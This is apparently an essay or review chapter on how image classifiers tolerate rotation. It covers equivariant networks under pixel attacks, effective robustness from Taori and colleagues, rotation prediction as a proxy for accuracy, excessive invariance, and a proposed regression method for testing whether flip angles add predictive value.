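Rotation-equivariant networks are designed to handle rotation, and Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found them significantly less vulnerable than ordinary networks to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report that equivariant filters can also improve robustness to pixel attacks. They built small networks of 4 or 10 layers without adversarial training. One design, which ran ordinary, rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant filters side by side in the first layer, kept more accuracy under attack than an ordinary network. A 10-layer network with only equivariant convolutions was 65.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with ε = 0.01, about a third of 8/255.

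The benefit depended heavily on the design. Placing an equivariant layer before the ordinary ones gave little robustness. The researchers also attacked pictures already corrupted by noise, blur, fog or other effects. At ε = 0.01, average accuracy was 7.3% for the ordinary network and 13.6% for a design with ordinary and rotation-equivariant branches. The design with three kinds of filter, which had done best of the mixed designs on clean pictures, scored only 3.0%.

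These results don't contradict Kamath and colleagues, who varied the rotations in the training data instead of comparing equivariant networks with ordinary ones. However, both of Wang and colleagues' attacks follow gradients. Tramèr and Boneh found that training can make a network's gradients misleading without protecting it from attacks that don't use them, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful check.

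### Other angles, small shifts and damaged pictures

A classifier that is accurate at one angle may not be accurate at another. According to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), training on upright and strongly rotated MNIST digits did not guarantee good accuracy at mild rotations. At the mildest angles, accuracy could even be lower than after training on upright digits alone. Training on strong noise, however, also protected against weaker noise. Worst-case accuracy accounts for differences between angles because it covers every angle in the range.

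Tolerance measured on clean images may also shrink when images are corrupted. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) reports this for shifts of a fraction of a pixel. Networks that had learned to tolerate such shifts tolerated them less as corruptions grew stronger, and in one network the relative loss of accuracy rose from 5% to as much as 23%. The shifts caused no loss in a network with exact shift invariance. If learned tolerance of rotation behaves the same way, a classifier would tolerate less camera tilt in fog than in clear weather.

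Large-scale training doesn't remove the differences between transformations either. DINOv2 lost less accuracy under random rotation than the other networks Rahman and colleagues compared. Yet in *Lost in Translation*, its robustness to the worst one-pixel shift was below 63%. The two studies used different classifiers on top of DINOv2 and different scores, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but good average accuracy under rotation doesn't guarantee stability under tiny shifts.

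### Natural shifts and the accuracy line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing pictures, and natural if the pictures are unmodified. The natural test sets include ImageNetV2, a new collection that follows ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

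Differences in overall accuracy make such comparisons misleading, because a model that is better at recognising ordinary pictures is usually better at recognising shifted ones too. In a plot of accuracy on shifted pictures against standard accuracy, the 78 models with standard training lie very close to a line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The line accounts for nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues fit the line after converting each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which gives more weight to improvements near 100%.

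Effective robustness is a model's height above this line:

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁)

Here a₁ is the model's standard accuracy, a₂ is its accuracy on shifted pictures, and β(a₁) is the line's prediction for a₂. Suppose one model scores 80% on standard pictures and 75% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts 70% for the first and 80% for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −4 points. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but only the first is more robust than expected from its standard accuracy.

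Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for pixel attacks. Across three other natural test sets, the correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.61.

The result was different for video, where a model had to classify a frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly. Effective robustness on two sets of videos had correlations of 0.84 and 0.70 with robustness to pixel attacks. Robustness to elastic distortion, a local warping that is probably the synthetic change most like rotation, had correlations of 0.58 to 0.75 with the video results but only 0.14 to 0.30 with the ImageNetV2 results. Neighbouring frames differ by small camera movements, so flip angles might predict stability on video better than accuracy on new photographs.

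Adversarially trained models accounted for much of the correlation with pixel attacks. On one set of videos, these models were 6.7 points above the line on average, but the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted test than the ordinary ResNet-50.

Rotation was not among the test conditions. However, the 204 models included several ResNet-18 networks that Engstrom and colleagues had trained on rotations and shifts, which provide some direct evidence:

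| Training | Standard accuracy | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 | Average under corruptions | Average under pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.3% | −0.05 points | 36.5% | 20% |
| Random, within 30° | 68.9% | +0.19 points | 32.9% | 19% |
| Random, within 40° | 68.4% | +0.73 points | 31.9% | 18% |
| Worst of ten, within 30° | 69.1% | +0.72 points | 34.1% | 23% |
| Worst of ten, within 40° | 68.6% | −0.05 points | 32.2% | 23% |

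Another ResNet-18 with standard training had an effective robustness of +0.46 points, so differences of half a point mean little. Training on rotations brought no consistent gain on ImageNetV2. It lowered accuracy under corruptions, partly because standard accuracy also fell. Worst-of-10 training slightly improved accuracy under pixel attacks, but most of these attacks were far weaker than the one Kamath and colleagues used.

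Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found stronger evidence that training on synthetic changes can help classifiers handle natural ones. They created ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. They also created DeepAugment, a training method that passes training pictures through an image-processing network after distorting the network's internal numbers.

Taori and colleagues confirmed the benefit on ImageNet-R, where DeepAugment combined with another augmentation method put a ResNet-50 10.2 points above the line. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The value of a synthetic change therefore depends on which natural shift an engineer cares about.

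Only training on larger, more varied datasets improved robustness across several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. Abbas and Deny found that networks trained on more images were also generally better at recognizing rotated objects. Tolerance of rotation and robustness to natural shifts could therefore rise together because both depend on the training data.

### Rotation as a clue to accuracy

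Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, used rotation to estimate accuracy on unlabelled pictures. They trained a network to name the object in a picture and to predict whether a program had rotated it by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The second task needs no human labels, because the program sets the rotation.

The researchers then made 500 altered test sets from CIFAR-10 and 500 from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Alterations that made rotations harder to recognise usually made objects harder to recognise too. The correlation between accuracy at recognising rotations and accuracy at recognising objects was 0.977 for CIFAR-10 and 0.883 for COCO. A line fitted to such results predicted 91.89% object accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set of real photographs. The actual accuracy was 88.15%.

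This correlation is useful for monitoring a classifier, but it doesn't measure tolerance of rotation, because a network unaffected by orientation would predict an image's rotation no better than chance. The correlation is also across test sets for a single network, so it can't show which of two networks is more robust.

*On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) found that accuracy rose with rotation invariance across CIFAR-10 models on all three test sets. Across 150 ImageNet models, the correlation between accuracy and invariance to colour removal was above 0.82 on every test set.

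The result depends on how the researchers measured invariance. Their main score, effective invariance, is zero when the prediction changes and otherwise increases with the classifier's confidence. On most datasets, an alternative score that compares the full sets of class probabilities did not correlate strongly with accuracy. Unlike effective robustness, these correlations don't separate robustness from standard accuracy.

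The most useful invariance also varies with the data. In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective* (2021), the gap between training and test accuracy was smallest with invariance to cropping on CIFAR-10, and with invariance to 3D viewpoint on ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models.

### A classifier that always answers "cat"

A program that answers "cat" with full confidence for every picture shows how far these measures differ from one another and from accuracy:

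| Measure | What it records | Result for the "cat" program |
|---|---|---|
| Flip angle | Smallest turn that changes the prediction | Never flips |
| Rate of invariance | Share of predictions that survive a random turn | 100% |
| Effective invariance | Unchanged predictions, weighted by confidence | Highest possible score |
| Accuracy at predicting the turn | Share of quarter turns identified | 25%, by guessing |
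| Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Share of pictures correct at every angle | 10% |

No pixel attack changes the program's answer either. A large flip angle is therefore valuable only when the classifier is also accurate.

Even an accurate classifier can tolerate rotation for a reason that doesn't make it robust to other changes. It might, for example, sort fruit by the proportions of red, yellow and green in the picture. Rotation would never change its prediction, apart from the effect of the corners, but a yellowish lamp might. A large flip angle doesn't show whether a classifier works this way or recognises the shape of a banana at any tilt.

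A classifier shows *excessive invariance* when the true label changes but its prediction does not, which is the opposite of a premature flip. Let λ(x) be the smallest rotation that changes the correct label of an image x, with λ(x) = ∞ if no rotation does. If the classifier labels the upright image correctly, its prediction changes too early when the flip angle is below λ(x) and too late when it is above.

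A larger flip angle is better only up to λ(x), although rotating an ordinary photograph by up to 30° rarely reaches that limit. The class of Singhal and colleagues' tilted video-game character changes after a further 10° of rotation, so a flip angle of 40° would reflect a mistake rather than robustness.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines the same difficulty with pixel changes. If a small change to the pixels can turn a 3 into what people would read as an 8, a classifier that keeps the same label after any change of that size must mislabel one of the two images.

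### How to test what flip angles add

A plain correlation between flip angles and accuracy on shifted pictures would not be enough, as four invented models illustrate:

| Model | Standard accuracy | Share of correct pictures with a flip angle above 30° | Accuracy on shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 58% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 70% | 70% |

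Tolerance of rotation correlates with accuracy on shifted pictures (0.71). But B does no better than A, and D no better than C, so standard accuracy explains the whole pattern.

A better comparison would measure many real models on the same upright pictures, with the same rotation software, and fit

L(a₂) = b₀ + b₁ L(a₁) + b₂ T

where L(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)) and T is the share in the third column. The coefficient b₂ shows whether tolerance of rotation adds anything to standard accuracy. In the invented example it is zero. The researchers should then check whether including T improves predictions for models left out of the fit. Leaving out whole families, such as all models trained on the same large collection, would reduce the risk that T merely identifies the training data.

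Models trained on rotated pictures should be analyzed separately, because that training can raise T without improving anything else. A researcher could test its effect more directly by training pairs of networks that differ only in whether their training pictures include rotations, repeating this with several random starting points, and comparing the networks' effective robustness. The ResNet-18 results resemble a small version of this experiment, but lack the repeated runs needed to tell a half-point improvement from chance.

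Each type of shift needs its own value of b₂. A reasonable guess, based on the results of Taori and colleagues, is that b₂ is largest for neighbouring video frames and close to zero for ImageNetV2.
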